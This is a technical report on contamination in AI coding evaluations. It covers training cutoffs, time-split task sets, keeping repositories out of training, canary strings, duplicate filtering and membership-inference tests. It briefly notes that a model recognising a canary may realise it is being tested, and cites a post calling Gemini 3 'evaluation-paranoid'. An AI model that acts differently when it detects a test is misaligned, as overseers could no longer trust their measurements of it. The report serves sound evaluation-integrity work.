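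These results could mislead a test builder, because a time split needs the date of the newest item in the training data, but the effective cutoff shows only where most of a model's knowledge lies. RedPajama's training data includes text from 2023, so tasks from 2020 to 2022 would be exposed if their solutions were in that text. The study is more useful as evidence that each source has its own cutoff, so a lab should record a separate date for each copy of its repository.

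*LLMLagBench* (2025) reports a similar gap for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI declared a cutoff of July 2024, but the model's reliable knowledge ended in September 2023. When asked for its cutoff, the model answered September 2021, so asking a model cannot replace checking records.

Newer work has found gaps in the other, more dangerous direction. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, about financial facts that first became public in that month. The researchers plotted each model's accuracy by month and fitted a curve that starts high, declines and then stays at a low level. If a model's knowledge stopped at its stated cutoff, accuracy should reach the low level in the month after the cutoff.

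| Model | Stated cutoff | First month at the low level | Range in repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

Sol has the largest gap, but the early end of its range is compatible with the stated date. Astra's gap is only about a month, but the estimate hardly changed when Li and colleagues resampled the questions. They tested both models through OpenAI's service, where a model can change without being renamed, so an update after release could also explain the gaps. Haiku's measured date matches its reliable cutoff, but Anthropic's data for that model runs to July 2025, and the test did not detect the last five months.

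Behavioural measurements like these can show that a stated cutoff is too early, but not that it is late enough, because a model may have trained on recent data and retained too little of it to answer questions about that period. A lab has to determine the actual cutoff from its training records.

### How many tasks are left

Suppose a repository yields 100 usable tasks a month from January to December. Across all training stages, model A's data ends in March and model B's in September, and the lab drops one further month as a margin. Model A then has 800 clean tasks, from May to December, and model B has 200, from November and December. A comparison of the two models on the same clean tasks can use only those 200.

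The 95% margin of error for a solve rate p on n tasks is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a solve rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 3.5 percentage points for 800 tasks and 6.9 points for 200. Both figures assume that the tasks are independent. If many come from the same project, a model that solves one will tend to solve the others, and the true margins are wider.

When comparing models A and B, the lab should use the 200 tasks they share rather than score A on all 800 of its tasks. If each model solves half the tasks and their results differ on a quarter of them, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 6.9 points either way. The additional 600 tasks make A's own score more precise, but they come from months in which B has no clean tasks, so including them would mix differences between the tasks with differences between the models.

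Model B's set grows by 100 tasks a month, so it would reach 800 at the end of the following June. Labs can rarely wait that long before a release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the latest date in its training summary. With a margin of one month, a time split based on that date would have left no clean tasks for a test before release. A lab in this position can shorten the margin and accept more risk, or test a checkpoint saved before the last data was added. If it can show from its records that the late data contained nothing from the repository, it can also use an earlier cutoff for these tasks.

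### How a fixed task set decays

If the lab keeps using the same 1,200 tasks, each new model will have been exposed to more of them. Suppose every model solves 50% of clean tasks and 70% of the ones it met in training. These rates are invented, and skill does not change at all between the models:

| Training data ends | Exposed tasks | Score on all 1,200 | Score on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
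| Previous December | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| March (model A) | 300 | 55% | 50% |
| September (model B) | 900 | 65% | 50% |
| December | 1,200 | 70% | None left |

A chart of the full scores shows a steady 20-point gain even though skill did not improve. All the tasks were clean for the oldest model and exposed for the newest, but the chart doesn't show this difference. If skill is rising too, exposure exaggerates the trend. The distortion shrinks near the top of the scale, since a model that solves 95% of clean tasks can gain at most 5 points from recall.

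A benchmark can decay in this way even if its designers planned for updates. The coding benchmark LiveCodeBench adds new problems over time so that testers can avoid the old ones. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, uses the benchmark's sixth release, which has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. The newest problems were 17 months old when the paper came out, and any model with training data from the summer of 2025 onwards could have been trained on all of them.

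To plot an accurate trend line, a lab has to collect new tasks regularly and run older models on them too. New tasks are uncontaminated for old models, so the lab can compare every model on the same tasks under the same conditions. The lab must therefore keep old models and the tools they ran with working.

### Dated public benchmarks

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach to coding tests on a large scale. It collected 511 problems from the programming-contest websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and tagged each with its contest date. A tester counts only problems dated after the model's cutoff, or after its release if the developer hasn't published a cutoff. Contests suit the method well because organisers keep the problems secret until the day, so the contest date is close to when any solution first appeared, whereas pull requests have no date that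 reliably shows this.

Among 52 models, Jain and colleagues found several whose performance dropped sharply at the expected point. A 33-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September 2023, the month the model was released. Because a base model has only been through pretraining, the problems had probably entered at that stage and affected every later model built on it. GPT-4o did worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, which matches its stated cutoff. Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, solved 36.5% of the problems from before February 2024 and 28.3% of those from then on.

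Scores for GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models did not change drastically from month to month. This is good evidence that the LeetCode problems hadn't simply become harder in September 2023, because harder problems should have lowered these models' scores too. The drop also occurred mainly on LeetCode, while AtCoder scores stayed fairly stable for all models, including DeepSeek's. The most likely explanation is that the training data contained many LeetCode solutions and few from AtCoder. Exposure can differ as much between two of a lab's repositories, so the lab should check the solve rate for each one separately.

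Jain and colleagues based their main comparison on problems from September 2023 or later because the DeepSeek models had been exposed to earlier ones. This left 349 of the 511 problems for comparing all the models. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was two months later, so it may still have been exposed to some of the remaining problems.

Two later benchmarks apply the idea to repositories. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that keeps producing new tasks from GitHub issues. Its developers run every model themselves, with the same simple agent program, the same prompts and normally the same limit of 128,000 tokens of context. They don't use the models' built-in tool calling, since only some models have it. This avoids the tool-format problem that OpenAI suspected of causing o3-mini's low score, but a model may do worse than it would with the tools its own developer built for it.

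SWE-bench-Live also collects new issues continuously. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes a fully automated process in which an AI agent builds a working environment for each task and runs the tests to check that the fix matches the issue. Models solved a much smaller share of these tasks than of those in older, fixed benchmarks, and did especially badly on changes to several files and on large codebases.

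Recall could explain part of that gap, but the two kinds of benchmark differ in other ways. According to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), SWE-bench-Live has 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, while the original SWE-bench has 2,294 from only 12. People put the original together by hand, and an automatic pipeline may let through more tasks with faulty tests, which would lower any model's solve rate. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note more generally that old and new benchmarks contain different tasks, so the difference in scores can't isolate the effect of memorisation. They add that a new task can still have weak tests.

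To test Astra, OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from flaws that became public between June and August 2026. That period begins after Astra's stated knowledge cutoff but before the date of its latest training data.

### What the dates can't settle

The solve rate on a lab's own code may drop after the cutoff because the newer tasks are harder, even if the model never recalled a solution. The newer tasks may also be easier, if models wrote more of their solutions, and then the solve rate can stay level across the cutoff even though exposure inflates it on the earlier tasks. A lab can correct for difficulty by running older models on the same tasks, as Li and colleagues did with four models released before the months they compared.

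Loss of familiarity is harder to rule out. A model trained on a March snapshot has learned where the code for saving progress was in March. By November, engineers may have moved that code to another folder and renamed half the functions, so the model will lose time looking for it under the old location and names. Its solve rate falls only because its knowledge of the codebase is out of date. Contest problems avoid this because each stands alone. In an internal test, loss of familiarity should lower the solve rate gradually, in line with the amount of restructuring, while recall of solutions should end fairly abruptly at the cutoff. With 100 tasks a month and a margin of nearly 10 points on each monthly score, the lab may not be able to tell the two patterns apart.

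Exposure may also leave the score unchanged. Li and colleagues asked Sol for the past quarterly earnings of 50 large US companies. It correctly answered 87% of the questions about results released before its knowledge began to decline and 31% of those about later results. They then gave it only the information available before each quarter and asked for a forecast. Relative to an older model's forecasts on the same questions, Sol's were not significantly worse for the later results than for the earlier ones. Knowing most of the earlier answers gave its forecasts no measurable advantage. Bug fixing may be different, since a remembered patch may be easier to use than a remembered number. Still, a lab shouldn't assume that every exposed task raises the score.

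Finally, a new task can have an old solution. In November, another team may find that its training program also loses its place in the data, and fix it the way the first team did in the spring. The ticket, branch and pull request are all new, so the automatic rule dates the task to November and keeps it. A model that trained on the first fix can adapt it with little reasoning. The strict rule dates the task to the spring, but the lab will only know this if it compares each new reference change with older code, including code in other repositories.

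## Keeping repositories out of training

If a lab keeps a repository out of a model's training data, it can test the model on any past change to that code. With a time split, it would have to wait for new pull requests after the training cutoff. But to exclude a repository, the lab has to find every copy of the code and everything derived from it before training starts, because there is no dependable way to remove a solution from a trained model.

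### What to exclude

A lab can exclude anything from a single record to everything connected with a repository. In the restart case, each choice leaves different material behind:

| Excluded from training | What can still expose the restart fix |
|---|---|
| The pull request's record | Later snapshots of the code, the bug report, agent transcripts |
| The files it changed | Tests and other programs that mention `data_position`, the bug report, agent transcripts |
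| The component: all the code for saving and restoring progress, with its tests and documentation | Copies in other components, the bug report, agent transcripts |
| The whole repository | Copies in other repositories, the bug report, agent transcripts |
| The repository and everything derived from it | Copies and descriptions that nobody traced back to it |

Removing only a pull request's record is easy but achieves little, because the merged code usually reaches the training data by a separate route. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how an open research project built a large training set of public code. The project took source code from an archive, using the latest version of each repository's main branch, and collected pull requests from a log of GitHub activity. If the project had deleted the restart pull request from the pull request data, the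 merged lines would still have been in the source code data.

Excluding only the changed files works until someone moves the code. If the exclusion list names `checkpoint.py` and an engineer later splits that file in two, the half with a new name goes into training. Excluding the whole component avoids this problem and usually excludes its tests too. A pull request that changes several components is a poor test task unless the lab excludes all of them.

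Even a rule that excludes whole repositories misses text about the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Django, a web framework, whose hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the prompt didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1, a detail from Django's release notes. Excluding Django's code but keeping its release notes would not have prevented this.

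### Exclusion lists and lineage tags

To filter out the repositories it has reserved for testing, a lab first needs a list of them. The list should give each repository a permanent identifier and include its former names, forks and internal copies. The lab then has to apply the list at every training stage, including to the files inside reinforcement-learning environments. If only the pretraining team uses the list, the team that builds practice tasks may include reserved code in them.

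Steps like this are easy to skip for some of the data. Lozhkov and colleagues let developers opt out, and removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations. They applied the opt-outs to source code, pull requests and issues, but not to documentation gathered from websites and package managers, which they also didn't check for benchmark answers. These omissions may be reasonable for a research dataset, but they mean a project's documentation could stay in the data after its code was removed.

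A list of repositories can't identify material that no longer sits in a repository. For that, the lab needs lineage tags, which are labels that follow data into whatever people or models make from it. Suppose the code for saving progress has the tag "reserved". When an agent opens one of its files, the transcript receives the tag. If a model then writes ten practice questions from the transcript, each question receives it as well, and the software that assembles the training data drops all ten. The general rule is that an output inherits the tags of all its inputs:

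tags(output) = tags(input₁) ∪ … ∪ tags(inputₙ)

This rule can exclude too many transcripts. An agent that searches the whole codebase for a word may read a line or two from dozens of components, and its transcript will inherit the tags of all of them. If most sessions start with such a search, the rule will exclude most transcripts from training. The lab could avoid this by hiding reserved components from agents unless the work requires them.

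Models can also carry information from one dataset to another. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that OpenAI generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialised internal models, and that these internal models may produce coding examples. If a lab trains such a model on reserved code, the model could write the restart fix into its successor's training data. Under a strict version of the tag rule, a model's output would inherit the tags of all its training data. If a lab finds this impractical, it can at least generate synthetic code only with models that never trained on the reserved repositories.

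Tags also fail when a person repeats tagged content elsewhere. For example, an engineer who reads a tagged fix and explains it in a chat message creates an untagged copy. To find such copies, the lab has to search the data itself.

### Exact matching

An exact search checks the training data for verbatim copies of the reference change, the hidden tests and the task description. Unusual names make good search terms. For example, `data_position` may occur in only a few hundred documents, which a person or a model can then check.

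Small differences in formatting can cause an exact search to miss a copy. Lozhkov and colleagues therefore ignored spaces and line breaks, as they had not in their previous project, when they removed benchmark problems and solutions. This matters a lot for code because many teams run software that automatically changes indentation and line breaks.

The removal threshold also has to suit the material. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 describes removing documents that contained at least five exact question-answer pairs from its benchmarks. That threshold works for a web page that reproduces a multiple-choice test, but a document containing even one reference change exposes the coding task it solves.

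### Near-duplicate matching

To find copies with small edits, the lab can break each text into short overlapping fragments and count how many two texts share. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of shared fragments divided by the number of distinct fragments in the two texts together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the restart fix contains this line:

`position = saved.get("data_position", 0)`

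If every name, quoted string, number and punctuation mark counts as one token, the line has ten tokens and eight fragments of three tokens each. They start with `position = saved` and end with `, 0 )`. Someone copies the line into another program and renames one or more things:

| Copied line | Shared fragments | Distinct fragments | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `offset = saved.get("data_position", 0)` | 7 | 9 | 0.78 |
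| `offset = state.get("data_position", 0)` | 5 | 11 | 0.45 |
| `offset = state.get("resume_offset", 0)` | 2 | 14 | 0.14 |

All three copies work the same way in a program that uses the new names consistently. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would catch only the first.

Lozhkov and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 with fragments of five tokens. They had hundreds of millions of files, too many to compare every pair, so they used MinHash. It runs every fragment of a file through a function that turns text into a number, and keeps the smallest result. The probability that two files have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with many functions gives each file a short fingerprint, and the software only needs to compare files whose fingerprints partly match.

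Deduplication doesn't remove test solutions from the data, because it keeps one file from each group of near-copies. It may even favour the solution, as when Lozhkov and colleagues kept the file with the latest commit date if other criteria were equal. If a lab applied the same rule to several snapshots of its own code, the versions of a file before and after the restart fix would probably count as near-copies, and deduplication would keep the one with the fix.

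Jaccard similarity is also a poor way to find a small change in a large file. If the fix has 100 distinct fragments and a file with 5,000 contains all of them, the similarity is only 100 / 5,000, or 2%. Dividing by the number of fragments in the fix is better, and gives 100%. For its longer benchmarks, Anthropic dropped documents with more than 40% overlap in sequences of 20 tokens, but it doesn't specify whether that means 40% of the document's sequences or 40% of the benchmark's. A filter based on the document's sequences would let the large file in this example through.

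### What gets through

Long fragments make a filter sensitive to renaming. If someone renames a variable that occurs at least once in every 20 tokens, no 20-token sequence stays the same, and the measured overlap is zero. The lab can compensate by replacing all names and strings with placeholders before comparing code. The three copied lines above would then match the original perfectly. But so would `retries = options.get("max_retries", 0)`, which has nothing to do with restarts, so the filter has to require longer matches to avoid discarding large amounts of ordinary code.

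Placeholders don't help if someone rewrites the training program in another language, because the Rust version of the fix may use the same idea as the Python version but share almost no sequences with it. They also don't help with a paraphrase such as "store how far we got through the documents, and start from zero if the file is too old to know", which reveals the solution, including the default value, without containing any code.

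Anthropic filtered the training data of Claude Opus 4.5 for exact matches, near matches and canaries, but still found rephrased questions, official solutions and model-written answers from AIME, an American mathematics competition. On one question, the model incorrectly gave the sum of 27,903 and 32,768 as 237, which is the correct answer to the problem. This suggests that the model remembered the answer.

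AIME questions are short and widely discussed, so they are harder to remove from web data than an obscure internal fix. But internal code can change form in more ways, because engineers constantly move, rename and rewrite it. A lab needs both text matching, which can find copies that have lost their tags, and the tags themselves, which can find translations and paraphrases that no longer resemble the original.

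### Canaries as a filtering device

A canary is a unique string, usually random letters and digits, that marks a document as one to leave out of training. The best-known example comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests published in 2022. Its tasks carried a hexadecimal string so that developers could find and drop any document containing it. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own canaries so that developers who had never heard of the new benchmark would still filter it out.

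Developers don't follow this convention consistently. Anthropic reports that it filters on the BIG-bench canary and one from the Alignment Research Center, and drops either the document or a whole collection of associated documents. According to the same post, Google searches for the text of the benchmarks instead of filtering on canaries. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, another LessWrong post, reports that Gemini 3 Pro can reliably reproduce the BIG-bench string. Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce it too, which is harder to explain given Anthropic's filtering.

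A model that recites the string was trained on some document containing it, but not necessarily on a benchmark, because blog posts about AI testing also quote the string. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argued that Google's method is stronger because it also finds benchmark questions in documents without a canary. The post on canaries describes that method as weaker, but they agree that a developer should ideally use both. That seems right for internal code, since the lab already has the text of its test tasks and can add canaries to its own files with little effort.

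OpenAI also recommends strictly adhering to canaries and password-protecting benchmarks posted online. Passwords help keep out web crawlers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic state that their crawlers don't bypass them. But passwords don't prevent a colleague from copying internal code into a training set.

#### How canaries get lost

A canary in code is usually a comment at the top of a file, and it protects only text that stays attached to that comment. Data preparation can easily separate the two. When Lozhkov and colleagues prepared pull requests for training, they included the full original version of a changed file only 20% of the time. Otherwise they kept the changed region with up to 32 lines on either side. They showed the edits themselves with three to ten lines of context. If the canary is on line 1 and a fix is on line 400, most training examples made this way would contain the fix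 without the canary.

Some preprocessing removes comments, as Lozhkov and colleagues did with the source files of scientific papers. Their software for removing personal data could also remove a canary, because it redacts passwords and access keys, and a canary looks much like an access key. Agents lose canaries too, since they often read only the part of a file they need.

The lab should therefore search for canaries before it splits, cleans or redacts anything. If it finds even one, it should exclude the entire repository, much as Anthropic drops associated documents. Anthropic also suggests that people who use public benchmarks add canaries to the models' responses. A lab could similarly have its agent software add a canary to every transcript from a reserved component. Before a test, the lab should remove the canaries from the snapshot, because a model that recognises one may realise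 that it is being tested.

### The costs of exclusion

Training on internal code can make a model considerably more useful to the lab's engineers, as it did with Google's specialised version of Gemini. A lab that excludes all its code gives up this benefit, along with examples of large, well-reviewed software that it can't easily buy.

Training a released model on internal code carries a security risk. Models can sometimes reproduce their training data exactly, so a customer might get the model to reveal a password or the name of an unannounced product. Lozhkov and colleagues used a separate model to find and redact names, email addresses, keys and passwords. Such redaction is sensible, but it leaves the code itself readable. For an AI company, how its training program works may be worth more to a competitor than any password in it. This gives labs a reason to keep internal code out of released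 models even if they never use it for tests.

### Three policies

A lab can exclude everything, training no model on its own repositories or on anything derived from them. Any past change could then serve as a test task for any model, with a low risk of leaks. The rule is simple to state, but it also excludes the transcripts of the lab's own engineers, which are among its best training material for coding agents. This loss grows as agents do more of the lab's work.

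A lab can train a separate internal version of its model on its own code for staff to use, and keep that code out of the released version so that it can test the released version on old pull requests. It still can't test the internal version on those tasks, even though that version is the one that would speed up its research. The separation also has to cover any synthetic data that the internal version writes for training the next released one.

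A lab can train on most of its code and reserve certain components for testing. The model can learn the company's libraries and conventions from the rest, so the test roughly measures how well it works in a familiar codebase on a problem it hasn't seen solved, which is what the lab wants to know. The test is a little too strict, because in daily use the model would know the reserved components too.

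For a lab that wants to test the model its engineers use, reserving components seems the best of the three options. The lab gives up only part of the training data, and the tasks don't expire. If a repository yields 100 usable tasks a month and the lab reserves a fifth of it, five years of history contain 1,200 reserved tasks. These tasks are clean for a new model as long as the lab excluded the reserved components at every stage and generated no synthetic code with models that had trained on them.

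Teams will want to reserve old code that nobody needs, which would make the test unrepresentative. Choosing components at random avoids this and lets the lab measure how much exposure raises scores. Closely connected components should be either all reserved or all included in training, because code that calls a reserved function often reveals what the function does.

The lab may also want to keep its most sensitive code, such as the code for its training methods, out of every model's training data. It can still test models on that code, but should report those results separately because the code may be harder than the rest.

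### What labs disclose about their own code

None of the four large developers below publishes an explicit rule on whether it trains released models on its own repositories. The closest thing is the summary of training content that the EU AI Act requires.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the training data may include data derived from employees' use of internal-only models. If this use includes coding sessions, Opus 5 may have been trained on transcripts of work on Anthropic's own code. The summary doesn't describe this use, and it neither mentions nor excludes Anthropic's repositories.

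OpenAI's summary for Astra lists source code and data that OpenAI and its vendors created to improve the model on various tasks. Its example is samples of knowledge work that professionals produced. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists datasets that Google generates "in the course of its business operations, or directly from its workforce". That description may or may not cover internal pull requests.

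Microsoft comes closest to ruling out training on its own code. Its *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026) lists the coding model's training data as public repositories, pull requests and commit histories, along with licensed, user and synthetic data. Microsoft answers "no" when asked whether it used any other sources. Private Microsoft code doesn't obviously fit any of these categories, but some of the synthetic data consists of questions about unidentified repositories and samples of their commits. Microsoft also reports that it removed near-duplicates across all its sources at once and filtered out its evaluation benchmarks.

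The research group AIAL grades these summaries from A+ to F in *GPAI Training Transparency*. For usefulness, it gave the summaries for Astra and Claude Opus 5 a D+, and those for Gemini 3 Pro and Microsoft's coding model a C. AIAL focuses mainly on copyright holders who want to know whether a developer used their work. But the summaries' vagueness is just as much of a problem for someone judging an internal coding test, who needs to ask the lab directly which repositories it excluded and at which training stages.

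### Benchmarks built on private code

Some benchmark builders rely on code that model developers can't download. SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has 1,865 problems that are substantially harder than those in SWE-bench Verified. One part is public and the rest is private, including tasks from companies' proprietary code. OpenAI checked the public part and found a few cases of contamination, rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified. No model reproduced a complete reference change. These findings are encouraging, but they don't show how much protection the private parts add.

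The test's private code should be safer because developers can't collect it from the web. But anyone who runs the test through a developer's service still needs an agreement that the developer won't train on the traffic.

CursorBench draws partly on Cursor's own codebase. This protects against contamination in other companies' models about as well as the private parts of SWE-Bench Pro do, as long as those companies don't train on sessions in which Cursor's engineers used their models. It doesn't protect against contamination in Cursor's own models, because Cursor has the code and decides what to train them on. OpenAI's tests on its internal pull requests have the same weakness, so a lab's result on its own code needs evidence that the lab excluded that code from training.

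## Checking training records and model probabilities

A lab has to check which tasks have solutions in its training data, even if it tried to exclude the repository. People inside the company can search the training data for each solution or measure the probability the model assigns to it. The search gives much stronger evidence because it examines the training data directly.

### Searching the training data

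For each task, the lab should search for four things, because a hit on each usually has a different explanation:

| Search for | Likely source of a hit |
|---|---|
| The whole reference change | A training example made from the pull request |
| Distinctive lines, such as those with `data_position` | A later snapshot, a draft, or a copy in another program |
| The tests | A later snapshot, or a practice task for reinforcement learning |
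| The task description or bug report | A copy of the bug tracker, perhaps with the diagnosis further down the thread |

If the lab wrote the hidden tests specifically for the evaluation and finds them in the training data, they came from the evaluation itself, so every other task in the set is suspect too.

The search should cover the data the model processed, which can differ from the datasets on the lab's list. A training run may skip most of one dataset and go through another four times. It helps to record how often and how late in training each hit occurred, since both affect how much the model retains.

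Short fragments make poor search terms because code repeats licence notices, function headers and standard phrases, so a partial match may be accidental. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) examined GitHub files that the builders of the Pile, an open training set, had held out. On average, 76.9% of the seven-word sequences in these files also occurred in the Pile's training data, although its builders had removed duplicate documents. To estimate how many accidental matches to expect, the lab can run the same search for changes that its engineers wrote after training ended.

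#### What a hit proves

A confirmed hit proves that the solution was in the training data, so the task is exposed, but it doesn't prove that the model learned the solution or can use it.

In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched open training sets for solutions to popular coding benchmarks, matching by both text and meaning. Models did significantly better on problems for which the training data contained similar solutions. Recall would explain this, but problems with many similar solutions online are also likely to be common and easy.

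When a search of the training data finds a test item, it seems to matter whether the problem and solution appear there as a pair. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the effects of data contamination in Code Intelligence*, built test sets from the training data of two large models, LLaMA and StarCoder. The training data contained only the problem for some sets, only the solution for others, both in separate places for others, and both as a pair for the rest. For comparison, they altered the same items so that the new versions could not have been in the training data. Only the paired items raised scores, by 13.41% on one measure of similarity to the reference text and 7.39% on another.

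On that evidence, a training example that pairs the restart bug report with its patch is more worrying than a snapshot that contains only the patch. But similarity to a reference doesn't establish whether a patch passes hidden tests, and one remembered detail can be enough to pass, as with the Django parameter that GPT-5.2 recalled. The lab should record whether each hit was paired, and still count unpaired hits as exposed.

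#### What an empty search misses

A search that finds nothing shows that the search terms weren't in the data. The data could still contain a paraphrased diagnosis, a translation into another language or a synthetic exercise based on the fix. Near-duplicate matching finds some of this material, and lineage tags identify some of the rest.

A search of the datasets can't find solutions that the model produced during reinforcement learning, so the lab should also search the model's saved attempts. It should also compare the training tasks with the test tasks by pull request number, which is quicker and more reliable than any text search.

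Some training data may no longer exist, because teams delete intermediate files and buy datasets they aren't allowed to keep. Finding no matches in 90% of the data doesn't rule out matches in the remaining 10%.

### Planted canaries

If a lab has put canaries in its files, it can test whether the model memorised them. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure for this that they call exposure. It is a number of bits, and has to be kept apart from exposure in the sense of a solution's presence in training, so "canary exposure" is the clearer name. The lab lists every string that could have been the canary, ranks them by the probability the model gives them, and calculates

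canary exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true string)

Suppose a comment next to the restart fix reads `# restart-audit 7f3a9`, and a program chose the five hexadecimal digits at random. There are 16⁵ possible endings, which is 2²⁰ or about a million. If the model ranks the true ending first, the canary exposure is 20 bits. At rank 1,024, it is 10 bits.

If a model was not trained on the comment, the true ending is equally likely to take any rank in the list. Half of all unseen canaries therefore score at least 1 bit by landing in the top half, so the median is about 1 bit. The chance of an unseen canary reaching 10 bits is 1 in 1,024. A lab that checks 200 canaries has about an 18% chance of finding at least one that scores this high by luck, so it should require more than 10 bits before it treats a single canary as proof.

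Scoring a million candidates for every file takes a lot of compute. The lab can instead rank the true string among 1,023 random alternatives, but this limits the result to at most 10 bits.

The advantage of this test is that innocent factors, such as skill, familiarity with the repository and habits shared with an earlier model, can't make a random string like `7f3a9` probable. The string must stay private, though, unlike the BIG-bench canary, which blog posts quote.

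A low result is much weaker evidence, because a model may train on a canary once and retain no measurable trace of it. The lab can measure the test's sensitivity by planting other canaries in ordinary training text, some once, some four times and some sixteen times. If only the canaries with sixteen copies score above chance, a low result for the restart canary doesn't rule out a single copy. A high result shows that the comment was in the training data, but the fix may have been cut from that example. Placing the comment inside the changed function makes that less likely.

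Canaries can't help with code that entered the training data before anyone planted them. For most old pull requests, the lab has to use the probability the model assigns to the code itself.

### Scoring the code itself

Membership inference means estimating from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Most methods start from the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token before reading it. With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so an unusually low loss may be a sign that the model was trained on the text.

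The simplest score is the average loss of a model M over a text x with N tokens:

L(x; M) = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Some text is easy to predict whether or not a model has met it. Comparison with a reference model R corrects for this by subtracting the second model's loss:

L(x; M) − L(x; R)

Min-K% Prob uses only the tokens the model found hardest. If S is the set containing the k% of tokens with the lowest probability, the score is

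−(1/|S|) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in S

It relies on the fact that unfamiliar text usually contains a few very improbable tokens, while text from the training data contains fewer. For all three scores, a lower value suggests exposure.

For the ten tokens of `position = saved.get("data_position", 0)`, the line from the restart fix, invented probabilities for a new model and an older one give these scores:

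| Token | New model | Loss in bits | Older model | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `position` | 1/8 | 3 | 1/8 | 3 |
| `=` | about 1 | 0 | about 1 | 0 |
| `saved` | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| `.` | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| `get` | about 1 | 0 | about 1 | 0 |
| `(` | about 1 | 0 | about 1 | 0 |
| `"data_position"` | 1/4 | 2 | 1/64 | 6 |
| `,` | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| `0` | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| `)` | about 1 | 0 | about 1 | 0 |
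| **Average loss** | | **0.9** | | **1.3** |
| **Min-20%** | | **2.5** | | **4.5** |

The new model's average loss is 0.4 bits below the older model's, and the whole difference comes from one token. Min-20% averages only the two hardest tokens, `position` and `"data_position"`, so the same difference is 2 bits there. Neither result yet shows whether the new model was trained on the fix or is simply better at predicting that a saved position has a name like `data_position`.

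### How well these tests work

Researchers usually report the accuracy of such tests as an AUC. This is the probability that the test ranks a random text from the training data as more suspicious than a random text from outside it. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

Duan and colleagues ran five tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, whose training data is public. No test reached 0.6 on any kind of text except GitHub code. On Wikipedia articles with the largest model, average loss scored 0.516, Min-K% 0.517 and comparison with a reference model 0.579. The researchers say the scores were low mainly because models process most of their data only about once, among billions of other tokens, and because texts inside and outside the training data share many phrases. The tests worked better on models that had gone through their data several times.

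Training files looked easier to identify in GitHub code, with AUCs of up to about 0.7, but Duan and colleagues doubt that code is really easier. They had removed held-out files that overlapped too much with the training data. Since most code overlaps heavily, the remaining files were unusual, and any model would assign them low probability. Stricter filtering raised the best AUC for the largest model from 0.690 to 0.908, although the model hadn't changed.

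#### The trap of comparing old text with new

To calibrate a test, a lab needs examples that were certainly not in the model's training data. Pull requests from after the training cutoff are the obvious choice, but a test calibrated on them may detect the age of the code rather than whether the model trained on it. When Duan and colleagues replaced their held-out Wikipedia articles with ones written from August 2023 onwards, the reference-model score rose from 0.579 to 0.796.

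*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed how misleading this can be. It compared older Wikipedia articles with articles from 2023 onwards, none of which the Pythia models had trained on. Min-K% should have found no difference, but it identified the older articles as training data with an AUC of about 0.7.

A lab that calibrates on recent pull requests could mistake the age of its old tasks for exposure. The comparison needs changes that the lab knows stayed out of training, from the same period as the tasks, in similar code and of similar length. A lab that reserved components at random has such changes.

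#### Pooling many changes

Maini and colleagues propose asking whether a model trained on a whole dataset, which they call dataset inference. The procedure for a repository would be:

1. Take a suspect set of changes and a comparison set of the same kind that certainly stayed out of training.
2. Score both sets with many membership tests. Maini and colleagues used 52, many of them variants of one another.
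3. On one half of each set, fit a linear model that learns which tests separate the two.
4. Apply that model to the other halves and use a t-test to check whether the average scores differ.

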